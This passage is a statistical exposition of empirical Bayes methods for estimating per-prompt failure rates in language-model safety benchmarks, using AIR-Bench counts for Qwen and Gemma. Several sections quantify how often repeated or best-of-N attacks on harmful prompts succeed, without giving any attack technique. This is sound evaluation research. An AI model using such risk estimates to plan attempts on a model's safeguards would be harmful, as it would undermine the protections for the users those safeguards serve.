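The book chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives this as a Bayes rule with an estimated prior. If the true means have variance $A$, the ideal weight on each measurement is $A/(A+1)$, and the expression in parentheses estimates that weight from the spread of the data. This weight plays the same role as $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ in the beta-binomial method.

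Estimating the prior adds surprisingly little error. For the simpler version that shrinks toward zero, the chapter shows that the average error is $1 + 2/(NA)$ times what it would be if $A$ were known. With ten measurements and $A=1$, the error is 20% larger, and with thousands of measurements the increase is negligible.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) introduced the baseball data that the Stan case study later reused. Three years earlier, the statistician John Tukey had doubted the value of such methods, telling a meeting that they would not save more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris deliberately included Clemente among the 18 players because he was an unusually good hitter and would be a hard case for the method. They first transformed the averages to make the noise about equal for all players.

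Shrinkage reduced the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season by 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01. The shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Shrinkage lowered his estimate from .400 to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

The weight on each player's own record was only 0.21, even after 45 at-bats. A beta prior that gave the same weight would count as much as about 170 extra at-bats at the group average. Pooling helped so much because professional hitters are so alike that their early differences are mostly luck, whereas test prompts can be far less alike.

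### A prior for AIR-Bench

The 150-trial run of AIR-Bench is a good test of predictions from a prior fitted to the five-trial run. Besides Qwen 2.5 7B, Broadwater and Broadwater tested a second small model, Gemma 3n E4B, on the same 5,694 prompts, at temperature 0.2 with GPT-4o mini as the judge. To confirm that the two runs were separate samples, they compared the 28,470 pairs of responses with matching prompt and trial numbers. Only 181 pairs were identical for Qwen and 11 for Gemma.

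Gemma failed much less often. Its aggregate failure rate was 0.63% in both runs, and it failed at least once on 84 prompts in the short run, compared with 290 in the long one.

The fits and predictions below are new calculations from these published counts. Broadwater and Broadwater did not fit a prior. They also do not publish how many prompts failed exactly once, twice and so on, which both maximum likelihood and the moment formula require. But two published numbers are enough to determine two parameters. For Qwen, the mean of the prior has to equal the aggregate rate of 7.5%, and the probability of five clean trials has to equal the share of prompts that had them, which is $4{,}923/5{,}694 = 0.8646$:

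$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = 0.075, \qquad \prod_{j=0}^{4}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} = 0.8646.$$

Each factor in the product is the probability that the next trial is clean, given that all earlier trials were clean. At $\alpha+\beta = 0.59$ the factors are 0.925, 0.972, 0.983, 0.988 and 0.990, and their product matches, so the prior for Qwen is about $\text{Beta}(0.044, 0.546)$. The same calculation for Gemma gives about $\text{Beta}(0.007, 1.08)$.

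Qwen's prior is strongly U-shaped. It implies that about 78% of the prompts fail less than 1% of the time and about 7% fail more than half the time. It adds only 0.59 borrowed trials to each prompt's data, compared with 170 at-bats for the baseball players, because prompts this different provide little information about one another. A prompt with one failure in five gets an estimate of $1.044/5.59$, or 19%, barely below its observed 20%. A prompt with no failures in five gets $0.044/5.59$, or 0.8%.

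Extending the product to 150 factors gives the share of prompts that should pass all 150 new trials. For Qwen, this share is 74.4%, so about 1,455 prompts should fail at least once.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 0 failures in 5 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Estimate after 1 failure in 5 | 19% | 17% |
| Prompts failing in 150 trials, predicted | 1,455 | 210 |
| Prompts failing in 150 trials, observed | 1,554 | 290 |
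| Previously clean prompts that fail, predicted | 690 | 127 |
| Previously clean prompts that fail, observed | 790 | 214 |
| Previously failing prompts that fail again, predicted | 765 | 83 |
| Previously failing prompts that fail again, observed | 764 | 76 |

The prediction is 6% too low for Qwen and 28% too low for Gemma. Qwen's entire shortfall comes from prompts that had been clean. Both predictions are still far better than those from the two extreme methods. For Gemma, treating each prompt's observed rate as its true rate would predict at most 84 failing prompts, and giving every prompt the aggregate rate would predict nearly 3,500.

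A prior like this can also give the risk from repeated attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which also assumes a beta distribution, distinguishes an attacker who retries one prompt from an attacker who sends a new one each time. With Qwen's fitted prior, twenty attempts on one randomly chosen AIR-Bench prompt have a 19% chance of producing at least one failure, while one attempt on each of twenty different prompts has a 79% chance. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases.

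### Why the Gemma prediction fell short

Some of the Gemma error is probably due to chance. Only 84 prompts failed in the short run, and random variation in a group that small could easily move the prediction by 30 prompts but is unlikely to move it by 80.

Eight Gemma prompts failed in the short run and then passed all 150 trials in the long one, but the fitted prior predicts only about one such prompt. For Qwen, it predicts six, and there were seven. A prompt that fails once in five trials and never in the next 150 probably has a very low failure rate, so Gemma seems to have many more prompts with low but nonzero failure rates than the fitted prior predicts.

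The fitted prior puts 91% of the prompts below a failure rate of one in a million, so in practice only a small failure-prone minority can ever fail. If instead about 80 prompts were failure-prone and each of the others failed once in 4,000 trials, the others would produce about seven failing prompts in the short run and about 200 in the long run, close to the observed counts. This background rate can't be the same for every prompt, because Broadwater and Broadwater could partly predict from the wording which clean prompts would later fail. Some of the background rate may also come from the judge, since a judge that very occasionally misreads a safe response would produce the same pattern.

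Five trials are very unlikely to detect a failure rate of one in 4,000, so the short run gives little direct information about how many such prompts there are. The estimate of their number therefore depends on the beta distribution's shape near zero, which has to be inferred from the prompts that fail often. Any two-parameter family has this weakness, and other methods estimate the shape from the data without assuming such a family.

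Kazdan and colleagues warn of the same problem. They used a beta-binomial fit to predict how many problems a model would solve, or how many harmful requests it would comply with, given up to thousands of attempts. Their test data had 10,000 attempts for each of 100 to 200 items covering programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the two earlier methods, one of which often predicted success rates above 100%. They also concentrated their trials on the hardest problems, while the other methods spread theirs evenly, so the fit may not explain all of the improvement. But they point out that predictions for many attempts depend almost entirely on the prior's shape near zero, and that a fitted beta may converge to the wrong prediction even with unlimited data.

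The estimates for individual prompts are less sensitive. Fitting Gemma's prior to the 290 failing prompts in the long run, instead of the 84 in the short one, gives about $\text{Beta}(0.011, 1.72)$. The estimate for a prompt with no failures in five trials then rises from 0.11% to 0.16%, and the estimate for a prompt with one failure falls from 17% to 15%. Both changes are small in percentage points, but the first is large for an evaluator who cares about the ratio between very low rates.

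A theorem in Morris helps explain this robustness. For binomial counts, the beta-based estimate has the same average squared error under every prior with a given mean and variance, because the estimate is a linear function of the count. An evaluator who has the mean and variance right but the shape wrong therefore gets the accuracy calculated under the beta model, though someone who knew the true shape could do better. The theorem assumes a known mean and variance, but Morris expects it to hold approximately when the evaluator estimates them reasonably well. It applies only to squared error, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a forecast of how many prompts will fail in 150 trials.

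### Learned priors and fixed priors

Many Bayesian evaluation methods skip the third step and use the same prior for every item in every evaluation. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a uniform prior as the default for comparing language models. In the case of two outcomes, this is $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, and the estimate for an item is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1 + x_i}{2 + n_i}.$$

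A uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials, one of which failed. After five real trials without a failure, it gives the 14% estimate mentioned earlier, whether the model almost never fails on the other prompts in the collection or fails on them half the time.

For Qwen this is about 18 times the estimate from the learned prior. Under the uniform prior, 96% of the clean prompts should fail at least once in 150 further trials, but only 16% of Qwen's and 3.8% of Gemma's did. The estimate is too high because half of the two borrowed trials fail, while the model fails only 7.5% of the time on this benchmark. Two borrowed trials would not be too many if they failed at a realistic rate.

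The next table compares the methods for Qwen with five trials per prompt. The last column is the root mean squared error, assuming the fitted prior has the right mean and variance.

| Method | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0% | 20% | 100% | 7.2 points |
| Complete pooling | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20.9 points |
| Fixed uniform prior | 14% | 29% | 86% | 14.5 points |
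| Learned beta prior | 0.8% | 19% | 90% | 6.8 points |

The uniform prior doubles the typical error of the raw rates. The learned prior reduces the raw rates' average squared error by only 11%, compared with the 71% reduction that Efron and Morris achieved. The raw rates are nearly good enough for an evaluator who mainly wants a low average error on a collection this polarized. The learned prior is more useful for the 4,923 clean prompts, because it replaces an estimate of exactly zero with a small positive rate and predicts roughly how many of these prompts will fail later.

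Hariri and colleagues instead aim to rank models by their average score and to say how certain the ranking is. With five trials per item, a uniform prior turns an average failure rate $a$ into $(1+5a)/7$, which preserves the order of the models. But the estimated failure rates are far too high. Qwen's rises from 7.5% to 19.6% and Gemma's from 0.63% to 14.7%, so Qwen's rate goes from about twelve times Gemma's to about a third higher.

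Hariri and colleagues' method can also use a more informative prior, built from earlier trials of the same items on a related model, such as a previous version or the base model before fine-tuning. The beta-binomial method instead uses results from other items on the same model. Each old trial counts as much as a new one, so the prior could make the estimates misleading if an update changed the model's behavior on some items. They illustrate the possible benefit with simulated models and leave a full study to later work.

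Some methods called "empirical Bayes" do not pool results across items. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a software package for deciding when an evaluation has run enough trials. For a single item, the package uses a beta prior whose parameters depend on that item's own results so far, which the paper acknowledges is not a prior in the strict Bayesian sense. The same trials affect the estimate twice, through the prior and through the update, and the results of other items do not affect it.

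One practical advantage of a fixed prior is that it works when there are too few items to learn a prior from. Another is that an item's estimate stays the same when someone adds or removes other items. With a learned prior, adding a thousand harmless prompts to AIR-Bench would lower the estimated failure rate of every existing prompt that had passed all five trials, even though none of those prompts had been run again.

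## Learning the spread of failure rates without assuming its shape

The beta prior predicted too few failing prompts for Gemma, probably because it has the wrong shape near zero. Robbins's method avoids choosing a shape. For some kinds of count data, the Bayes estimate depends only on how common each count is, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing or estimating the prior.

### Robbins' formula

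The simplest case is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many chances to happen and each chance is small, such as a driver's accidents in a year. If the expected number is $\theta$, the probability of $x$ events is $e^{-\theta}\theta^x/x!$. Suppose $\theta$ varies between drivers with an unknown distribution $G$, and let $f(x)$ be the expected share of drivers with $x$ accidents. Bayes' rule gives

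$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] = \frac{\int \theta\, e^{-\theta}\theta^{x}/x!\; dG(\theta)}{\int e^{-\theta}\theta^{x}/x!\; dG(\theta)} = (x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)}.$$

The second step works because $\theta\cdot\theta^x/x!$ equals $(x+1)\,\theta^{x+1}/(x+1)!$, which turns the numerator into $x+1$ times $f(x+1)$. The right side no longer contains $G$. With $N(x)$ for the number of drivers who actually had $x$ accidents, the estimate is

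$$\hat\theta(x) = (x+1)\,\frac{N(x+1)}{N(x)}.$$

The next table applies this to one year of claims by 9,461 customers of a European car insurer. The last column assumes a gamma prior, the counterpart for Poisson counts of the beta prior for binomial counts.

| Claims this year | Customers | Expected claims next year (Robbins) | Expected claims next year (gamma prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
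| 1 | 1,317 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.80 |

The formula predicts that the 7,840 customers who made no claims this year will make 1,317 claims in total next year, which is the number of customers who made exactly one claim this year. According to Zhang, such predictions are unbiased even if each driver's accident rate is fixed rather than drawn at random.

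An evaluator can use the same formula when failures are rare and each item gets many trials. If an item has failure rate $p$, its number of failures in $n$ trials is approximately Poisson with mean $\theta = np$, and any probability calculated from the Poisson distribution is within $p$ of the exact binomial value. Suppose 1,000 items get 100 trials each, 800 of them never fail and 60 fail once. The estimate for an item that never failed is $60/800 = 0.075$ failures per 100 trials, or a rate of 0.075%. The approximation doesn't fit items that fail half the time, but in 100 trials such items practically never fail fewer than twice, so they don't affect this estimate. With only five trials, they have a 3% chance of passing every time, so the approximation is no longer safe.

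### Noisy ratios

The estimates at the bottom of the insurance table make no sense. Customers with five claims are estimated to have more than three times the risk of customers with six, and the customer with seven is estimated to have none. Each estimate depends on the ratio of two neighboring counts, and the counts for five, six, seven and eight claims are only 4, 4, 1 and 0. One more customer with six claims would raise the estimate for customers with five from 6.00 to 7.50.

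Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, shows the same problem in butterfly counts from the early 1940s. Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and caught 14 species twelve times each, 6 species thirteen times, 12 species fourteen times and 6 species fifteen times. For species caught twelve, thirteen and fourteen times, the raw formula gives expected catches of 5.6, 28 and 7.5. Efron therefore fitted a smooth curve to the counts before applying the formula. The curve fitted very well, but the formula still turned small bumps in the curve into large swings in the expected catches. The result implied that pooling reduces the average squared error from 6.60 to 4.27. Efron found this suspect, because a smooth model of the prior implied a reduction only to 6.55.

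Greenshtein and Ritov report that the formula is close to optimal for very large collections but performs poorly in small and moderate ones. Besides smoothing, they recommend forcing the estimates to rise with the count. The true Bayes estimate always rises this way, because a higher count is evidence for a higher rate under any prior. A simple method is to average neighboring estimates that are in the wrong order, weighted by the number of customers. In the insurance table, this gives everyone with five or more claims an estimate of 3.44. The estimates then no longer fall as claims rise, but 3.44 is still about twice what the gamma prior gives.

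Neither repair addresses what Greenshtein and Ritov call an inherent inefficiency. The estimate for customers with five claims uses only the numbers of customers with five and six claims, although every customer's record contains some information about $G$. This inefficiency is a good reason to estimate $G$ after all.

### What a fixed number of trials can reveal

With only a few trials per item, the evaluator needs the binomial version of the formula. The same algebra gives

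$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid x \text{ failures in } n] = \frac{x+1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{f_{n+1}(x+1)}{f_n(x)},$$

where $f_n(x)$ is the expected share of items with $x$ failures in $n$ trials. The numerator requires the results of $n+1$ trials, and the evaluator has only $n$. Robbins got around this by setting one trial aside. With five trials per item, the evaluator estimates each rate from the first four and uses the fifth only to fill in the numerator. Robbins thought that this sacrifices little when there are many trials, but doubted that it was the best possible method.

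No method can fully recover the missing trial. The probability of $x$ failures in $n$ trials is a polynomial of degree $n$ in $p$, so the expected counts depend on $G$ only through its first $n$ moments, the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$. The best estimate also depends on the average of $p^{n+1}$. For an item that failed every time, for example, it is the average of $p^{n+1}$ divided by the average of $p^n$.

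Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give a simple unbiased estimate of each moment that the data do determine:

$$\hat m_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{X_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad k \le n.$$

Each term is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials of item $i$ in which every trial failed.

Suppose an evaluator runs each of 1,000 items twice, and 900 never fail, 40 fail once and 60 fail twice. The estimated first two moments of the failure rates are 0.08 and 0.06. In collection A, 88% of the items never fail, 8% fail half the time and 4% always fail. In collection B, about 10.7% of the items fail three quarters of the time and the rest never fail. Both collections have these moments and expected counts of exactly 900, 40 and 60.

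| Failures in 2 trials | Best estimate in A | Best estimate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 83% | 75% |

Running a million more items twice each would not help to tell A from B. A third trial of each item would, because 5.0% of the items in A fail all three trials, compared with 4.5% in B.

The evaluator can still put limits on the estimate. Unless every item has the same failure rate, one more clean trial lowers the estimate and one more failure raises it. The best estimate for one failure in two trials therefore lies between the estimates for a single clean trial and a single failed one, and two trials per item are enough to determine both. Here they are 2.2% and 75%, a range too wide to be useful. The range is much narrower with five trials per item. In the earlier collection, where 100 items fail 40% of the time and 900 fail 5% of the time, the same reasoning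 gives a range of 5.6% to 11.4% for the estimate after one failure in five, and the correct value is 9.3%.

Tian and colleagues also measured how well any method can recover $G$ as a whole. They used the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distribution of the observed rates can be wrong by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, however many items there are. Matching moments reduces this error to order $1/n$ when there are enough items. No method can guarantee an expected error below $1/(4n)$, which is 5 percentage points for five trials.

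This is a worst case, and real distributions can be easier. Tian and colleagues took 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each and recovered the distribution of delay rates very closely from ten or fewer records per flight. A collection whose rates don't vary is also easy to recognize. They tested whether the probability that a puppy is male differs between dog litters, and estimated that this probability averages 0.497 across litters and its square averages 0.249. The square of 0.497 is 0.247, so the estimated variance between litters is only about 0.002.

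### One trial per item

Many evaluations run each item once. The only moment they determine is the mean $m$, which is the aggregate failure rate. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the item failure rates, the best estimates are

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{failed}] = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{passed}] = m - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-m}.$$

The variance can be anything from zero to $m(1-m)$, and one trial per item gives no information about where it lies in this range. With an aggregate rate of 5%, the best estimate of a failed item's failure rate is 5% if all items are alike, 25% if their rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 100% if each item either always fails or never does.

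Software with a built-in prior will still produce an estimate for every item. But how far each estimate moves from the aggregate rate depends on the spread that someone assumed when choosing the prior, and adding more items won't correct a bad choice.

With 5% more trials, however, the evaluator can get a usable estimate of $\sigma^2$ by rerunning the items that failed, about 50 out of 1,000. This works because the best estimate of a failed item's failure rate is the probability that it fails again. If the standard deviation is 10 points, 12 or 13 of the 50 will fail again, which is about 25%, with a standard error of about 6 points.

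### Fitting the distribution by maximum likelihood

In the 1960s the psychologist F. M. Lord studied the same problem with people in place of test items. Each person has some probability of answering a question correctly, and the researcher wants to estimate how these probabilities are distributed over the population from a test with only a few questions. The standard solution is now *nonparametric maximum likelihood*, which goes back to a 1956 paper by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. Out of all possible distributions of rates, it selects one that makes the observed counts most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this solution to Lord's problem.

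In practice the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a grid of possible failure rates $r_1, \dots, r_J$ from 0% to 100%, with extra points near zero.
2. Calculate the binomial probability $f(x \mid r_j)$ of every possible count at every rate on the grid.
3. Give all the rates the same weight, $w_j = 1/J$.
4. Treat the current weights as the prior, and calculate for each item the probability that it has each rate. The average of these probabilities over all the items gives the new weights:

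$$w_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{w_j\, f(x_i \mid r_j)}{\sum_k w_k\, f(x_i \mid r_k)}.$$

5. Repeat step 4 until the weights stop changing.
6. Estimate each item's failure rate by its posterior mean:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\sum_j r_j\, w_j\, f(x_i \mid r_j)}{\sum_j w_j\, f(x_i \mid r_j)}.$$

Steps 4 and 5 are an example of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. We can apply them to the 1,000 items with two trials each, using a coarse grid of 0%, 50% and 100% with equal starting weights. An item is four times as likely to have no failures if its failure rate is 0% than if it is 50%, so the first round assigns 80% of each item with no failures to the 0% rate and 20% to the 50% rate. An item with one failure is assigned entirely to the 50% rate, because the other two rates can't produce that result. An item with two failures is assigned 20% to the 50% rate and 80% to the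 100% rate. The new weights are 72%, 23% and 5%. Further rounds bring them to 88%, 8% and 4%, which are the weights in collection A.

The algorithm returned A only because the grid did not contain 75%. On a finer grid, B has exactly the same likelihood as A. Vinayak and colleagues point out that only one set of shares of items with each count fits best, but many distributions can produce it. The starting weights and the algorithm determine which of these distributions the software returns. Sometimes no distribution reproduces the observed counts, for example because they vary less than they would from binomial noise alone. The method then fits the closest counts that some distribution can produce.

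EM can take many rounds, and Efron describes the computation as forbidding until recently. But the log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Roger Koenker and Ivan Mizera used this fact in 2014 to compute the maximum likelihood estimate with modern convex optimization. Vinayak and colleagues proved that this estimate's error in recovering $G$ shrinks as fast as that of any method, both for a handful of trials per item and for moderately large numbers. Moment matching no longer achieves this rate once the number of trials per item exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of items, because the high moments become too noisy.

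The fitted distribution usually consists of a few isolated rates, even if the true one is smooth. Efron simulated 3,200 observations from a smooth prior and fitted a model flexible enough to approximate nonparametric maximum likelihood. The fitted prior put almost all its weight on three points, yet the mean squared error of the estimates was still only 0.006 above the separable oracle's 0.489. The shape of the prior matters more when judging a single item, because a three-point prior allows only three possible failure rates. Efron prefers to try very smooth priors first and check that they fit the data.

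Greenshtein and Ritov have found in their experience that stopping the algorithm early improves the estimates considerably, because it leaves the distribution smoother. They also warn that when nearly all the true values are zero, maximum likelihood mostly detects noise. Many safety benchmarks are close to this situation.

### Rates near zero and repeated attempts

Predicting what happens under many attempts depends on the part of $G$ that is hardest to estimate. The expected share of items that stay clean through $k$ attempts is

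$$S(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, dG(p).$$

For large $k$, almost all items with failure rates well above $1/k$ have failed, so $S(k)$ depends only on how many items have rates of about $1/k$ or less.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used this to explain an earlier finding about attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The share of harmful prompts on which no attempt has succeeded falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, $k$, even though for any single prompt the probability that no attempt succeeds falls exponentially, which is much faster. The paper proved that the power law $k^{-b}$ appears when the density of $G$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and (under mild conditions) only then. At every stage, enough prompts with even lower rates remain to slow the decline. The paper found densities of this kind for several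 frontier models of the time on 159 harmful prompts, and for small models on 128 mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the decline, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

For a beta prior, the exponent $b$ is $\alpha$. With Qwen's fitted $\alpha$ of 0.044, ten times as many attempts would reduce the number of clean prompts by only about 10%.

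I would not trust this extrapolation very far. One prior for Gemma is the beta distribution fitted to the long run, $\text{Beta}(0.011, 1.72)$. The crude alternative has about 80 failure-prone prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 4,000 for all the rest. Both imply that about 290 prompts fail at least once in 150 trials, and between 85 and 100 in five trials. In 10,000 trials, the beta prior implies about 540 such prompts and the alternative about 5,200, nearly the whole benchmark. A nonparametric fit to the short run could not show which prior is right.

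Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that with $n$ trials per item, they can count the items whose rates appear to lie below $1/n$ but can't see how the rates are distributed in that range. They therefore assume that the distribution belongs to a parametric family. In simulations where they knew the true exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. Their family had a third parameter for the highest possible rate, which they considered critical because success rates often reached only 1% or 10%. Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that such a parameter did not improve their predictions.

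More trials on the right items help more than a better family. Kazdan and colleagues derived how to divide a fixed number of trials among items in order to predict the result of $k$ attempts with a simple plug-in estimator. The ideal number for item $i$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p_i\,(1-p_i)^{2k-1}},$$

which is largest at $p_i = 1/(2k)$. To predict 1,000 attempts, an evaluator should concentrate on items that fail about once in 2,000 trials. Nobody knows in advance which items these are, so the practical version keeps testing the items on which attacks have succeeded least. In simulations with many easy items and a few very hard ones, this did far better than an even division, though Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate the benefit in their real data. An evaluator who wants to forecast many attempts should therefore spend extra trials on the clean items, whereas rerunning the failed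 ones is the cheap way to estimate the overall spread.

### Code, prompts and borrowed priors

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, measured the shape of $G$ directly for *symbolic programs*, which are ordinary code such as Python scripts, and *prompt programs*, which are instructions that a language model carries out afresh for every input. For each of 70 tasks, they had a language model write ten programs of each kind, and ran each program on about 100 inputs. The unit here is a program that faces many different inputs, not one fixed prompt, but the statistical problem is the same.

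Nearly all of the symbolic programs were either completely right or completely wrong, which explains why programmers can trust code that passes three tests. If every program is either always right or always wrong, a single pass is enough to show that a program is always right. The success rates of prompt programs were spread much more widely, and many of these programs were almost always right. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a program that passes three tests has only a 19% chance of being right more than 95% of the time.

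The shape also depends on the model. The distribution for prompt programs looked more like the one for code with GPT-5 mini than with the weaker GPT-4o mini. On the same tasks, the resemblance may be even closer with models stronger than GPT-5 mini, so a prior measured on last year's model could be badly out of date.

For a new prompt program with only a few test results, Zheng and colleagues build a prior from other programs, a method they call *Retrieved Approximate Prior* (RAP). It starts from a collection of tasks and prompt programs with known results. For each test example, RAP finds the 100 tasks with the most similar text. It then picks the five programs whose successes and failures on those tasks agree best with the new program's. If program $i$ succeeded $a_i$ times and failed $b_i$ times, the prior is

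$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{Beta}(a_i+1,\; b_i+1).$$

RAP scales each component down so that it counts for at most 40 trials, or fewer if it conflicts strongly with the new program's results. It then adds the new successes and failures to every component.

In tests on 60 prompt programs for exam questions, coding and simulated household tasks, RAP predicted performance on 200 further tasks better than either a uniform prior or a prior built from the whole collection. It did so even when the collection contained no tasks from the same domain. A prior of this kind could also supply the spread of failure rates, which can't be estimated from one trial per item. But RAP takes more runs than the "few examples", because the new program also has to run on the retrieved tasks before RAP can compare it with the others.

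The last step also departs from Bayes' rule, which would give more weight to the components that predicted the new results better. RAP updates each component but leaves the five weights equal. Suppose RAP retrieved only two programs, with success rates of 90% and 30%, each counting as 40 trials, and the new program passes five tests out of five. RAP would estimate the new program's success rate at 64%, while Bayes' rule would give 91%. The error is smaller when the retrieved programs resemble one another, as they are meant to in RAP.

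Similar wording also does not always mean similar performance. Zheng and colleagues found that chemistry and engineering questions are worded similarly, but the success rates of prompt programs on the two subjects have quite different distributions.

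## What a pooled estimate says about a single item

A pooled estimate can be very accurate on average and still badly wrong about the item an evaluator most needs to know about. Suppose a model is tested five times on each of 1,000 items, and its true failure rate is 2% on 999 of them and 60% on the last. A beta prior that matches the mean and variance of these rates has $\alpha+\beta = 59$, so an item's own five trials get only 8% of the weight in its estimate. Pooling reduces the average squared error by 92% compared with using the raw rates.

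The most likely result for the dangerous item is three failures in five trials, which matches its true failure rate of 60%. Pooling lowers that estimate to 6.6%, and even five failures in five trials would give only 9.7%. Pooling therefore raises the item's typical error from 22 to 53 percentage points. This item accounts for over 90% of the squared error that remains after pooling, but the total across all items is still far smaller than without pooling.

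Part of the error comes from the beta prior, because no beta distribution can describe a tight cluster with one distant exception. An analyst who knew the exact composition of the collection would estimate a failure rate of 49% for an item that failed three times, but only 5% for one that failed twice, since about four of the sound items will fail twice by chance. The dangerous item has a 32% chance of failing no more than twice, and it would then look fairly safe even under a perfect prior.

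### Capping the movement

In the early 1970s Efron and Morris proposed a compromise called *limited translation*: pool as usual, but never move an estimate more than a fixed distance from the observed value. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, give the formula for a measurement $x$ with noise variance 1, when the true values have mean zero and variance $A$:

$$\delta(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{A}{A+1}\,x & \text{if } |x| \le k(A+1), \\[4pt] x - k\,\text{sign}(x) & \text{if } |x| > k(A+1). \end{cases}$$

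The cap $k$ is measured in standard errors. Koenker and Gu derive the rule by assuming that some fraction of the observations come from an arbitrary distribution that the prior doesn't describe.

Far from the mean, the estimate is the measurement moved by $k$, so its expected squared error is $1+k^2$. With a cap of one standard error, no item's expected squared error can be more than twice that of its raw measurement. Ordinary pooling has no such limit. The cost is a smaller gain on average if the prior was right after all. Suppose the cap takes effect for observations more than $D$ standard deviations from the mean. The share of pooling's benefit that it gives up is

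$$2\left[(1+D^2)(1-\Phi(D)) - D\,\varphi(D)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. This is 15% for $D=1$, 5% for $D=1.5$ and 1% for $D=2$. For the baseball players, a cap of one standard error gives up 11% of the benefit. It changes Clemente's estimate from .290 to about .334, much closer to the .346 he went on to hit.

The cap needs an adjustment for failure counts, because the usual standard error is zero when no failures are observed. One solution is to apply the cap to $\arcsin\sqrt{x_i/n}$, which has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ at most failure rates. The next table shows the results for the 1,000 items, again with a cap of one standard error.

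| Failures in 5 | Beta prior | Beta prior with cap | Exact composition known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 38% | 49% |
| 4 | 8% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 95% | 60% |

The cap reduces the dangerous item's typical error from 53 points to 30. The average squared error is still 91% below that of the raw rates, compared with 92% without the cap. The cap worsens the estimates for sound items that fail by chance, since the four or so that fail twice now get an estimate of 20%. This is worthwhile for most safety evaluations, because a few more trials will show that those four items are sound. The cap does not improve the estimate for a dangerous item that happens to pass all its trials.

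### Intervals that hold on average

Analysts often report the middle 95% of an item's posterior distribution as an interval for its failure rate. This treats the fitted prior as if it were known exactly. For normal measurements that share one variance, Morris corrects the interval by adding a term to the posterior variance:

$$\frac{2B^2}{N-3}\,(x_i-\bar{x})^2,$$

where $B$ is the weight on the group mean and $N$ is the number of items. The correction is largest for extreme items, whose estimates depend most on how much the method pools. Morris' intervals for the 18 baseball players were 37% shorter than the usual ones and contained all 18 season averages. The usual intervals missed Thurman Munson, who started at about .175 and finished at .318.

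With thousands of items the extra term is negligible, but it assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution. In the collection of 1,000 items, nearly all the spread comes from the one dangerous item, and the standard error of the estimated variance is about as large as the variance itself. In some runs the method would estimate zero spread and give every item a rate of about 2%.

A more basic limitation is that a 95% *empirical Bayes confidence interval* is designed to contain the true rate for 95% of items on average, not with 95% probability for each item. With the beta prior above, the intervals contain the true rates of 99.9% of the items. But the dangerous item's interval never contains its true rate of 60%, because the upper end stays below 20% even after five failures. Morris warns of the same problem when one true value is far from the others, which are all equal.

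Even the average coverage can fall below the stated level if the prior has the wrong shape. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2022) proves that the ordinary 95% interval for normal measurements can cover as few as 74% of the true values, and the 90% interval as few as 63%. The worst case occurs when pooling is nearly complete, because the 95% interval then runs from about 1.96 standard deviations below the mean of the true values to 1.96 above it. By Chebyshev's inequality, up to $1/1.96^2$, or 26%, of a distribution can lie that far from its mean.

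Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that coverage is off by less than 5 points if an item's own data get at least 30% of the weight. That weight is 21% for the baseball players, below the threshold, and 89% for the Qwen prompts, well above it. But the rule assumes roughly normal errors, and the Qwen failure counts, which come from five trials, are far from normal.

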